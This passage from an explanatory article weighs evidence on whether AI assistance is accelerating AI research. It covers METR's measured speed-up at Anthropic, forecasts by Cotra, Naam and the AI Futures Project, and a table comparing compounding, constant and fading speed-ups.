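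If AI's help with research were now decisive, the company with the best internal AI should be pulling ahead of the others. Tadepalli observes that Google DeepMind has caught up, although many people, including him, had stopped counting it as a leading laboratory. He grants that the other companies may still have better unreleased models, in which case the gap might have closed only between released models.

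Naam's central claim could be right even if METR's figures are too. With r below 1, AI can still speed up progress for a while before the effect fades. Cotra's calculation allows for this too, because the uplift must keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old pace. If the uplift stopped growing at 10, progress would slow again. Naam concedes that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he asks for better data.

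### A speed-up and a speed-up that compounds

METR measured how much faster progress at Anthropic had become. An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing, and the November forecasts of that growth are extrapolations. Cotra writes that superintelligence within a year follows from a naive extrapolation *if* the acceleration compounds.

The table starts from the same measurement, progress at twice the old pace, and shows how long it would then take to make as much progress as the old pace would produce in ten years.

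| What happens to the speed-up | Time to make ten years' worth of old progress |
|---|---|
| It doubles every six months | 1.5 years |
| It doubles every year | 2.2 years |
| It stays at 2 | 5 years |
| It fades, with the extra speed halving every year | 8.6 years |

A single measurement can't distinguish these cases, because all four begin at 2. That takes at least two measurements at different times. The AI Futures Project made a rough attempt at this with its figures of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. The extra speed rose from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold, in six months. If it kept rising 3.5-fold every six months, AI progress would be about 3.5 times as fast in May 2027 and nearly 10 times as fast that November.

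But METR would not have been surprised if the total acceleration had been only 1.3. If AI caused all of it, and the May figure is right, the extra speed from AI rose only from 0.2 to 0.3. Growth at that rate would give a speed-up of about 1.5 in May 2027 and 1.7 in November. Both extrapolations are within METR's uncertainty today, but by next May they differ by more than a factor of two. Repeating METR's assessment and recording how many chips Anthropic uses for experiments could probably distinguish them before anyone knows when AGI will arrive.
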